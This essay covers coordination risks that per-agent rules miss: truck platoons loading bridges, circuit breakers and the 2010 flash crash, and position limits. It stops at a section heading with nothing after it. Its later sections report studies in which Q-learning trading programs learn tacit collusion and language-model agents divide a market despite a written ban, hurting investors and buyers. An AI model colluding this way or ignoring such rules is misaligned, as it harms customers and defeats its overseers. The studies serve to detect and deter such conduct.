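Weight limits apply to individual trucks, but a bridge has to carry all the trucks on it at once. Lawmakers wrote following-distance laws to prevent collisions, but the laws also used to give bridges some protection by keeping heavy trucks apart. In 2018 Oregon exempted vehicles with connected braking from its law against following too closely, and did not require operators to notify the state's transport department, which looks after the bridges.

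The department later commissioned *Impact of Truck Platooning on Loading of Bridges in Oregon* (Scott, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which simulated platoons of two and three trucks crossing 749 bridge designs. On a single 15 m span, one of the state's two most common layouts, two legal trucks 10 feet apart produced 22 per cent more bending than one truck, and 39 per cent more shear, the force that tends to slice through a beam. At 30 feet or more, the increase was under 5 per cent. Longer spans can hold more of the platoon at once, and in the worst case, three of the same trucks 10 feet apart produced 2.15 times the bending of one.

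Engineers design bridges for more than one legal truck, so these ratios do not mean that a bridge would fail. In the engineering magazine ASPIRE (2022), Lubin Gao of the Federal Highway Administration reported a comparison of platoon loads with the rated strength of 163,292 bridges on major American roads. The table shows how many bridges were rated too weak for each platoon, excluding those already rated too weak for standard design loads. Spacing is the distance from the last axle of one truck to the first axle of the next.

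| Trucks in platoon | 30 feet apart | 50 feet apart | 70 feet apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,468 | 497 | 70 |
| 3 | 2,309 | 652 | 85 |
| 4 | 2,583 | 665 | 89 |

A single truck did not exceed the rating of any of these bridges. The worst platoon exceeded the rating of only 1.6 per cent, mostly bridges with longer spans. Spacing made more difference than the number of trucks. Moving four trucks from 30 to 70 feet apart removed 97 per cent of the shortfalls, while cutting the platoon from four trucks to two and keeping the 30-foot spacing removed 43 per cent. The 13 m gap, about 43 feet between bumpers and somewhat more between axles, is close to the spacing in the middle column.

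Fatigue is a more likely problem for bridges than collapse. Kozy and colleagues took truck traffic records from 32 sites in six states and grouped some of the heavy trucks into simulated platoons. They concluded that the safety factors engineers use when rating bridges for strength need no adjustment, but that fatigue could shorten the life of some steel bridges with medium and long spans. However, one study they review found that, on some spans, a platoon causes less fatigue than the same trucks crossing separately, because the bridge goes through fewer stress cycles.

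Coordination could even justify a higher weight limit. In a study for the Nebraska Department of Transportation, researchers considered platoons that weigh their own axles and report the results. Engineers normally allow for uncertainty about truck weights. The researchers found that, with less uncertainty, loads well above the legal limit could meet the usual reliability target for trucks with special permits.

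### What a certificate for one vehicle can establish

A test of one vehicle can detect string instability if the vehicle ahead varies its speed over a wide enough range of frequencies. Gunter and colleagues identified this instability from tests with two cars, although their model underestimated how much the slowdown would grow in the line of eight cars.

Such a certificate can also cover lines of any length. Besselink and Johansson prove that if every vehicle passes on less than a fixed fraction, below 1, of the disturbance it receives, the disturbances in the line stay within a limit that does not depend on the line's length. This holds even if each vehicle adds disturbances of its own, provided they are not too large. A regulator could therefore approve vehicles one at a time and let them join or leave platoons freely. But the limit may be too high to be useful. If each vehicle passes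 on up to 95 per cent of a speed error and adds up to 0.5 m/s, the error can approach 0.5 / (1 − 0.95), or 10 m/s.

The regulator also has to decide what the certificate measures. *Network Systems and String Stability* (Stüdli, Seron and Middleton, 2017) gives an example in which the total energy of a disturbance stays bounded as the line gets longer, but its peak keeps growing. The frequency test limits energy, while a collision can depend on the peak. Hammerl and colleagues instead require that the largest difference in speed between neighbouring trucks does not grow down the line. The direction of the test also matters if vehicles respond to the one behind. In another example from Stüdli and colleagues, lengthening the line did not increase the effect of a disturbance at the front on the last vehicle, but it did increase the effect of a disturbance at the back on the first.

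A single vehicle's certificate cannot establish the length of the barrier that merging drivers will meet or the weight a bridge will carry, because both depend on which other vehicles are nearby. It could establish that a truck will widen its gap as it approaches a vulnerable bridge, but the benefit depends on how many other trucks do the same. In a study of congested traffic on a 200 m span, cited by Kozy and colleagues, the load fell by 10 per cent when a tenth of trucks kept the recommended gap and by 47 per cent when nine-tenths did.

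## Market circuit breakers when traders react alike

A circuit breaker is already a group rule, because it halts trading across a whole market when prices, which reflect every trader's orders, move past a set threshold. However, it assumes that traders will react differently from one another. A halt adds no money to the market and changes nobody's holdings. It helps if the delay brings in buyers who think the price has fallen too far, or gives frightened sellers time to change their minds. If everyone still wants to sell when trading reopens, prices will continue to fall.

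### How American halts work

The investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes two kinds of halt. One stops the entire stock market when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
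| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the three levels today are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day, so after a Level 1 halt the index can fall to 13 per cent below yesterday's close before trading stops again.

The other kind, called "limit up-limit down", applies to single stocks. Exchanges set a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes and allow no trades outside it. With a 5 per cent band, a stock that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Depending on the stock's price and category, the band may also be 10 or 20 per cent, or the lesser of 15 cents and 75 per cent.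 For many stocks it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. Because the band follows the average, a stock can lose a great deal of value without a pause if it falls slowly.

The market-wide thresholds stay fixed all day, and every trader knows how far away the next one is.

### Selling before the halt

Suppose the index is down 5.5 per cent and ten funds each hold shares they might want to sell later in the day. Each fund's sale would lower the index by 0.25 percentage points. Their managers worry about being unable to sell during a halt, so all ten decide to sell now. Together the sales would take the fall to 8 per cent, but trading stops at 7 per cent. The rush to sell before a halt therefore causes one after the sixth sale, and the other four funds are left holding their shares.

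This is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell before it and so make it more likely. It can happen without any contact between the funds. If every manager had expected the others to wait, waiting would have been sensible and the fall could have stayed at 5.5 per cent. But since only six can sell before the halt, a manager who suspects the others are nervous has a reason to sell first. The pattern would break if the funds reacted differently. If four of them saw a bargain and each bought as much as one of the others sold, the fall would stop at 6 per cent.

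Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, made an early formal case that halts can increase price swings by causing people to trade sooner than they otherwise would. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show that the effect can arise even in a market with no panic and no hidden information. Their model has two investors, an optimist and a pessimist, who trade one stock. The argument runs as follows:

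1. The optimist borrows money to buy extra stock. Without a circuit breaker, the price lies between the two investors' valuations, and the richer investor has more influence on it.
2. Once a halt begins, nobody can sell until the end of the day. A borrower could lose everything in that time, so the optimist stops borrowing and sells the extra stock as the halt arrives.
3. The pessimist has to buy that stock. The price must therefore fall to the pessimist's valuation, however little of the market's wealth the pessimist owns.
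4. Both investors foresee this, so the price starts to drop faster as it nears the threshold. Larger swings make it more likely to get there.

In the main numerical example, the optimist starts with 90 per cent of the wealth and trading halts after a 5 per cent fall. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold is about 6 per cent, almost twice what it would be without a circuit breaker. The effect is weaker later in the day because the closure would be shorter. It is stronger when the pessimist is poorer, since the price then has further to fall from the optimist's valuation to the pessimist's. So the traders who would buy must be willing to do so just before a halt; it isn't enough for traders to hold different opinions.

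The model probably overstates the danger of a Level 1 halt, which lasts 15 minutes rather than the rest of the day. It also leaves out most of the problems that a halt could solve. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that circuit breakers do better in models where some traders know more than others, because a pause gives information time to spread. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes breakers as the standard tool against runs, in which traders' failure to coordinate sends prices into a downward spiral, but considers them poorly understood.

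### Evidence from halts and near misses

The published version of the model, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), includes a test on real prices. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the researchers used trades from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. As the market moved closer to a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume grew, and sharp falls became more likely. The magnet effect predicts this pattern, but bad news could produce much of it too. Something alarming is usually happening when a market has lost 6 per cent, and nobody can observe the same day without a circuit breaker.

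The first American market-wide halt came on 27 October 1997, under a rule that set thresholds in points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average. A fall of 350 points, or 4.5 per cent, stopped trading for 30 minutes. The Dow reached the next threshold, 550 points, only 24 minutes after the market reopened, and the exchanges closed early. Regulators later replaced the points with percentages and set the thresholds further apart.

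China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new breaker halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index hit the first threshold and then the second, seven minutes after trading resumed. It hit both again on 7 January, in a session that lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, nervous holders had a strong reason to sell at once, before the market closed. In the ten-fund example, eight sales after the reopening would have been enough to close it.

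Two bad days are too little evidence to separate the magnet effect from the fears that had already shaken Chinese shares in 2015, but they show that a 15-minute pause may bring in too few buyers. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that China needed a wider band than the United States because its market was already more volatile. Chen and colleagues also warn regulators not to base a threshold on price records from before the breaker existed. Those records don't include the selling that the breaker itself will cause, so regulators who rely on them will underestimate how often trading will halt.

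The four US trading halts of March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, went better. The times and closing prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Start of the 7% halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index's fall never reached 13 per cent. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. Both bodies have an interest in the result, since exchanges run the halts. The MIT Golub Center had the impression that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold.

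These four days are a poor test of the question because stock traders had almost no time to sell in anticipation of three of the halts. Those three came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, and the one on 16 March came after one second, before most of the index's stocks had opened. On 18 March, prices slid towards the threshold over a couple of hours, then fell further after the halt before recovering.

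A near miss in April 2025 closely resembles the ten-fund example. By 3 p.m. on a Friday, the S&P 500 had fallen 5.56 per cent since the previous close, according to Money's *Could Automatic Trading Halts Stop a Stock Market Crash?* It was 1.44 percentage points from the threshold for a market-wide halt, with 25 minutes left before the 3:25 cut-off. Being that close did not push the market down to the threshold, and no market-wide halt followed that day. By 11 a.m. the next Monday, however, exchanges had halted 163 individual stocks and funds under the single-stock rule.

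Traders may also react alike because they have all learned something true. In that case a halt delays an unavoidable price change. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as prices neared the threshold in March 2020, and that it might have managed without the halts. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied E-mini halts that began immediately after the release of economic data and found that prices tended to overshoot the level the news justified. The finding is an association, so the halts may have caused the overshooting or simply occurred when traders were overreacting.

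### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

Worries about Greek debt had unsettled the market all day, and buyers were already scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a cap is a per-agent rule that keeps one seller small relative to the market, and it works as long as high volume means that many people want to buy.

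High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, so they soon wanted to sell. With few other buyers, they passed contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. A volume of 27,000 allows a seller limited to 9 per cent of market volume to sell another 2,430 contracts, about twelve times as many as the high-frequency traders had just added.

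For several minutes, the program had been selling faster because other traders' volume was rising, and its own selling was partly causing that rise. The order took about 20 minutes. The same company had handled an earlier sale of similar size by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

By 2:45:28 the buy orders in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell had widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

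In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined individual account records and found that prices fell 5.1 per cent in the 13 minutes before the trading pause and rose 6.4 per cent in the 23 minutes after it. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by selling ahead of slower traders when buyers were scarce. They recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, so that buyers and sellers return together and speed gives no advantage.

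A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing suggests it did. The large seller kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the recovery must have come from other traders, which is how a pause is supposed to work. The official report also credits the pause with easing the pressure to sell and letting buyers return.

The pause also had the advantage of being harder to anticipate than a daily threshold. It responded to a sudden drop in a market with few orders left, so hardly anyone could have sold ahead of it. The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports a related design, finding that a halt triggered by volatility produces a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

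### When every firm pauses at once

The market for individual shares had a separate crisis that afternoon, and pauses helped to cause it. Many trading firms had their own circuit breakers, which stopped their programs when prices moved too far so that staff could check what was happening. This is prudent for one firm but, as with Germany's solar inverters at 50.2 Hz, it is dangerous when many do it at once. The sharp fall in the index stopped many firms' programs at about the same time, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market completely.

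With these firms gone, the only quotes left for some orders "at the market price" were placeholders. Dealers had posted these at absurd prices to meet a duty to quote continuously, and never expected to trade at them. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

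The market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading because the Dow fell by less than 10 per cent, which was the lowest threshold at the time, according to the SEC.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks, but only on its own exchange. According to a CME Group analysis, orders for three of them went to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures pause and while the E-mini was already rising. Subrahmanyam had modeled something similar in a 1994 paper. In the model, traders who fear a halt on the main market move to a smaller one, so prices become steadier on the main market and more volatile on the smaller one.

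CME Group (2010) called for uniform price limits across all markets in shares and related contracts. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused a stock on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. Limit up-limit down bands later replaced this rule. Aldrich, Heckenbach and Laughlin (2014), in *The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading*, still listed uncoordinated limits among exchanges as a possible contributor to market failure during extremely heavy trading.

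### Linked products, separate halts

A rule that covers every exchange can still treat related products separately. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to the basket's value because traders compare the two. On the morning of 24 August 2015, during a worldwide sell-off, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many shares. Nearly half of the securities these funds owned did not start trading on time, according to an SEC report described in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders could no longer value the baskets reliably, and the prices of some funds collapsed.

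The single-stock rule then halted trading 1,278 times. Of those halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, so for many products one pause did not restore orderly trading. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halt at all. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC study blamed opening procedures and trading rules for worsening the volatility. Missing share prices can't fully explain it, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently even though every Nasdaq-listed stock opened on schedule.

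The limits for futures and shares still did not match in March 2020. E-mini futures could fall no more than 5 per cent overnight, while the stock market's first halt came at a 7 per cent fall. Before three of the four halts, futures had reached their limit during the night, so traders could not use them to judge how much further prices were likely to fall. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent. It also arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares after a 15-minute halt, to give stock traders a price to work from. A New York Stock Exchange rule proposal in a 2022 SEC release adds joint tests of the market-wide circuit breaker and a report after every halt.

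### Price limits compared with halts

Exchanges can also use a price limit, which keeps trading open but refuses prices too far from a recent one. Many Asian exchanges prefer price limits, while American and European exchanges tend to prefer trading halts. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated both with 1,000 artificial traders and one stock worth 10,000. For part of each run, 15 per cent of orders turned into mistaken sales at the best available price. Traders whose losses grew too large then began to sell too. When the rules were too loose to take effect, the price fell by about 20 per cent.

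Both rules had the same two settings, the largest move allowed and the period over which they measured it. One step in the table is the time one trader takes to place an order.

| Move allowed | Measured over | Average fall with a price limit | Average fall with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 steps | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 steps | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 steps | 12.3% | 7.0% |

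The two rules usually performed about equally well over long periods, but the limit did worse over short ones because sell orders piled up at the lowest permitted price. If the limit moved down before these orders expired, which took 10,000 steps, they stayed above it and new orders gathered below them, so any price recovery had to work through all of them. When the researchers changed the limit to cancel orders outside the permitted range, most of the difference disappeared in settings that allowed only small price moves.

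Mizuta and Yagi restrict their conclusion to mistaken orders in single stocks, and their model's design favours halts in two ways. First, the mistaken orders and the panic selling stop after a time, so any rule that makes everyone wait will help. Second, the artificial traders base their orders on the stock's value, recent price changes and chance, but never on the prospect of a halt, so the magnet effect cannot appear.

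### AI traders with the same view

If many investors use similar AI models, a pause in trading may bring in fewer differing views than it used to. A human trader might use 15 minutes to reconsider or to consult someone who disagrees, but a hundred programs trained on the same data could spend the time analysing the same news and reach the same conclusion again.

Meng and Chen (2026) model this similarity in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* by giving each program's forecast an error that all the programs share and an error of its own. As with the correlated requests to the database, adding more programs averages out only the errors that are not shared. Suppose the two kinds of error are equally variable before weighting. With the paper's baseline similarity of 0.6, the average forecast of 100 programs has a typical error about 60 per cent as large as a single program's. If the programs' errors were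 independent, the figure would be 10 per cent.

The paper concludes that prices are most accurate at a higher level of AI use than the level at which the market is least fragile. It also reports that institutions' portfolios became 42 per cent more similar between 2013 and 2024. That figure comes from a simulation fitted to patterns in regulatory filings, so it does not measure how alike real AI traders have become.

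Meng and Chen cite works that emphasise how AI could link firms' risks together and make extreme losses worse, including a 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators. The report warns about what could happen, and the recorded halts of 2015, 2016 and 2020 do not isolate the effect of AI.

The official account of the 2010 flash crash only partly supports Meng and Chen's description of it as the work of similar programs following similar strategies. The large seller and the high-frequency traders used quite different programs, and the damage came from how they responded to each other. Similarity mattered more in the second crisis, when many firms' safety pauses took effect together. More varied trading strategies might therefore not have prevented the first fall, but if firms had set their pauses differently from one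 another, more buyers might have stayed in the market afterwards.

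## Trading limits on single firms and algorithms that coordinate

Circuit breakers act on a whole market, but most other trading controls apply to one firm at a time. These controls can stop a single trader from placing a reckless order or building up an enormous holding, but they do not limit the combined holdings of several traders. Regulators deal with this by counting traders as one if they act under an agreement or common control. This works less well for trading programs that learn from experience, because they can produce the same results as an agreement without making one.

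### Checks on orders and positions

A pre-trade risk check is an automatic test that a broker or trading firm runs on each order before it reaches the exchange. It typically rejects orders that are far too large, are priced far from the market price, or would take the trader past a credit limit. An order limit caps the size of each order, or how many orders a trader may send in a given time. A position limit caps the number of contracts a trader may hold.

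Suppose ten traders can each order up to 20 contracts at a time and hold up to 100. Each places five orders for 20 contracts, and every order passes every check. Together they hold 1,000 contracts. If only enough of the commodity is available to deliver on 800, the sellers may have to pay the traders a very high price to cancel the other 200. No trader with 100 contracts could cause that shortage alone. Halving the 100-contract limit would not help if twice as many traders took part.

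### Counting several traders as one

Under the CFTC's rules, published in eCFR's *Limits on Positions*, traders must add positions together in three situations:

- **Ownership or control.** Anyone who controls trading in an account, or owns at least 10 per cent of it, must count its positions with their own.
- **Agreement.** People who act under an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding" count as a single person.
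- **Identical strategies.** Anyone who holds or controls several accounts with substantially identical trading strategies must combine them in proportion to their share of each.

CME Group's *Position Limits* describes the same ownership and control tests for the exchange's own limits. If the ten traders have even an implied understanding, the CFTC's rules treat them as one person with 1,000 contracts, ten times the limit.

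A company that owns 10 per cent or more of another can obtain an exemption if the two trade independently. Neither may know the other's trading decisions, and they must use separately developed trading systems, so they would not qualify if they used the same trading program. But two unrelated firms that buy the same program from one supplier need no exemption, because neither owns or controls the other. The rule on identical strategies does not cover them either, because it applies to accounts that one person holds or controls.

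American securities law treats shareholders similarly, but it requires disclosure rather than limiting what they own. Investors must generally report a holding of more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares. Three funds with 2 per cent each are below that level individually, but exceed it if they form a group. The law firm Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* explains that, under amendments adopted in 2023, shares bought by one member after a group forms count towards the whole group's holding.

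The SEC had also proposed a rule stating that people who "act as" a group count as a group, but it issued guidance instead, according to Thompson Coburn's *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). The guidance still requires some evidence of concerted action or an informal agreement but does not clearly define what conduct is enough, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Letter to SEC on Investor Group Status*.

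### Earning more by trading less

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market to test whether trading programs could learn to collude without communicating. In the basic version, the same two programs trade a new asset each period, knowing what it will be worth at the end of that period. They trade against people who buy and sell at random, and against investors who respond to the price but ignore news. A market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell, sets the price based on total orders.

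The programs profit from what they know, but their own buying pushes the price towards the asset's true value. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every contract they buy raises the price by one cent. Leaving out the random orders, the model's formulas give these results:

| Contracts each program buys | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 (competition) | $8.00 | $1,600 each |
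| 300 and 300 (cartel) | $6.00 | $1,800 each |
| 450 and 300 (one breaks ranks) | $7.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Position limits cannot prevent this kind of collusion, because the programs hold fewer contracts when they collude than when they compete. Aggregating their positions doesn't help either, since the total falls from 800 to 600 when they collude. A limit of 300 per trader would even restrict competing programs to the cartel's quantities.

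The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often as time goes on. After each period it updates the value of the action it took. With the paper's main settings, the update is

new value = 0.99 × old value + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

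The programs store only the previous period's price and asset value. They send no messages and have no information about who else is trading. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignore news, the programs' profits ended up about 10 per cent above the competitive level, which was about three-quarters of the way to the profits of a perfect cartel. The investors who ignored news bore almost all of the cost.

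### Punishment through prices

In that market, the programs sustained collusion by reacting to prices. Both traded cautiously if the price had moved moderately in the previous period, but a sharp move led both to trade aggressively, which reduced their profits. In the table's example, a program that stops colluding gains $225 in that period but loses $200 in each later period of full competition. Two such periods are enough to make the deviation unprofitable, provided the other program always detects it.

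The two programs learn the punishment without anyone programming it. Early in training, when they often act at random, aggressive trading is profitable. Once both trade aggressively most of the time, their estimates of its value fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that cautious trading earns more after a moderate price change. Both become cautious after such changes, which keeps later price changes moderate and so sustains the caution. After a sharp price change, each program still estimates that aggressive trading is best, and the resulting aggressive trading works as a punishment.

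Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding unexpected orders to the market. On average, the programs did not react to an extra order of about 0.25 per cent of a program's usual trade. Extra orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all led the programs to trade aggressively in the next period, to a similar degree, and to react more weakly in the period after that. When they removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit from collusion disappeared. This is strong evidence that the programs used prices to enforce the collusion.

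### A shared learning bias

When there is a lot of random trading, the programs can learn too little from prices about what the other did, so punishment through prices fails. The programs still earned more than they would under competition, because both had learned to undervalue aggressive trading.

Suppose a program values an aggressive strategy at 10, which is correct on average, and a cautious one at 8. Ignoring the part of the update that concerns future periods, a loss of 1,000 caused by random orders lowers the aggressive strategy's value to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1. The program switches to the cautious strategy and may never try the aggressive one often enough to correct the estimate. A lucky profit of 1,000 would instead raise the value to 19.9, so the program would keep using the strategy, and later results would bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more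 lasting effect than good luck, and aggressive strategies are more exposed to both.

When the researchers forced one program in the noisier market to trade more heavily for a period, it earned more and the other lost money but did not respond. The same intervention in the market with little random trading led both programs to trade aggressively in the next period. Because the programs in the noisier market do not adjust to each other, their behaviour is closer to correlation than to coordination. Outsiders still lose, and prices carry less information about what assets are worth.

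These two causes call for different remedies. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory may prevent punishment through prices but worsen the learning bias. In their simulations, which tested two to nine traders, adding traders generally reduced collusion. In a March 2025 version of the paper, they say that identical algorithms help produce both kinds of collusion but are not essential. Collusion is therefore a concern if unrelated firms buy similar systems.

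### Market makers and wide spreads

Market makers earn the spread, the difference between their buying and selling prices. If they all keep it wide, every investor pays more. Human dealers did this long before trading programs could learn. Han (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, recounts a case from 1994, when American shares usually traded in eighths of a dollar. Two economists, Christie and Schultz, found that dealers on the Nasdaq market avoided odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Brokerage firms later paid about $900 million to settle a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing. Some dealers had openly harassed others who narrowed their spreads. Such contact can serve as evidence in court, but programs that learn separately may not leave any.

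Han simulated market makers that used separate Q-learning programs. In one example, two market makers can each quote 0.8 or 0.41 above the market's middle price, and the lower quote wins the order. If both quote 0.8, each earns 0.40 on average. If both quote 0.41, each earns 0.205. A market maker that undercuts the other earns 0.41, only 0.01 more than if both had quoted 0.8, while the other earns nothing. Under some settings, the theoretical long-run result is the lower quote, but programs that initially favour the higher one may never reach it.

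Han describes the result as cooperation rather than collusion because these programs have no memory and so cannot punish undercutting. With more quotes to choose from, the programs often avoided the lowest one, even when it was the only stable choice for each market maker acting alone. When Han built less randomness into their choices, they favoured the lowest quote. Han also proves that even an infinite number of market makers would not necessarily bring the spread down to its minimum. Adding competitors may therefore help in some markets but do little in others.

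Exchanges can try to narrow spreads through their fees. Many pay market makers a rebate on each share and charge the investors who trade with them. Suppose market makers quote two cents away from the middle price and could move to one cent. Without a rebate, a market maker who moved would need twice as many orders to earn the same. A rebate of 0.2 cents reduces that to 2.2/1.2, or about 1.8 times as many, which may still be too many. If none of them narrows its quotes, investors pay the original two cents plus the fee that funds the rebate. A rebate of a full cent would give market makers more reason to narrow their quotes, but the fee would then cancel what investors saved.

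*Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (Han, 2022) shows this problem in simulations. Rebates lowered investors' total costs only when investors were sensitive to those costs. Han suggests that regulators may need a minimum rebate as well as a maximum fee. When prices were volatile, the necessary fee could cancel nearly all the benefit, and with enough market makers, rebates raised costs. Han also tried charging market makers and paying investors. Market makers then tended to widen their spreads, but held back if investors were sensitive to costs, so investors could end up paying less.

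### Language models as sellers

Language models can start to coordinate much sooner, because they can reason about a market they have never traded in. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents run two competing firms that sold the same two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and a larger total supply lowered the price. The agents saw recent quantities, prices and profits and kept notes on their plans, but could not message each other.

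Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival, so the two could divide the market by each making only that product. An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, shows how this could raise profits. A product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity, and each unit cost 40 or 50 to make. If each firm chose its best response to the other, both would earn about 1,444 a round and the price would be 63.3. If they divided the market, each could earn 1,800 and the price would be 70. A firm could then earn another 200 in a round by breaking the arrangement and also making some of its rival's product. Even so, when the firms' costs differed in this way, Lin and colleagues' agents divided the market in all ten reported runs.

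Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, running each 90 times. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and market division but set no penalty. In the third, a program checked public market data for signs of collusion and imposed penalties. These began with a warning, followed by fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and the program could suspend a firm as a last resort. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms specialised and how concentrated the market was.

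| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall, though this varied by model. It lowered the average score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score for GPT-5 Mini pairs rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs. Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion, but enforced penalties lowered the score for all six pairings, including those that combined models from different companies.

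Penalties work by making collusion less profitable. The condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give is

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

By Lin and colleagues' figures, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round. A 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which would remove the incentive if the chance of a fine were at least 57 per cent. With a 75 per cent fine, the chance would need to be at least 27 per cent. The penalty depends on the market's pattern, so no one has to prove that the firms made an agreement.

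The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because agents in that condition also received a notice every round about their status and how to recover from a penalty, while the written ban stayed the same. The fall in profits may partly reflect the fines themselves, so it does not directly measure what buyers gained. The researchers also judged success by specialisation and concentration, two of the things the program penalised, and they acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy such measures without competing properly. Suspending one firm in a two-firm market also leaves the other with a monopoly, though the program used suspension only 12 times, compared with 427 fines.

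According to the review by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found similar risks in auctions. Affonso (2026) also found that sellers and the platforms they use can separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

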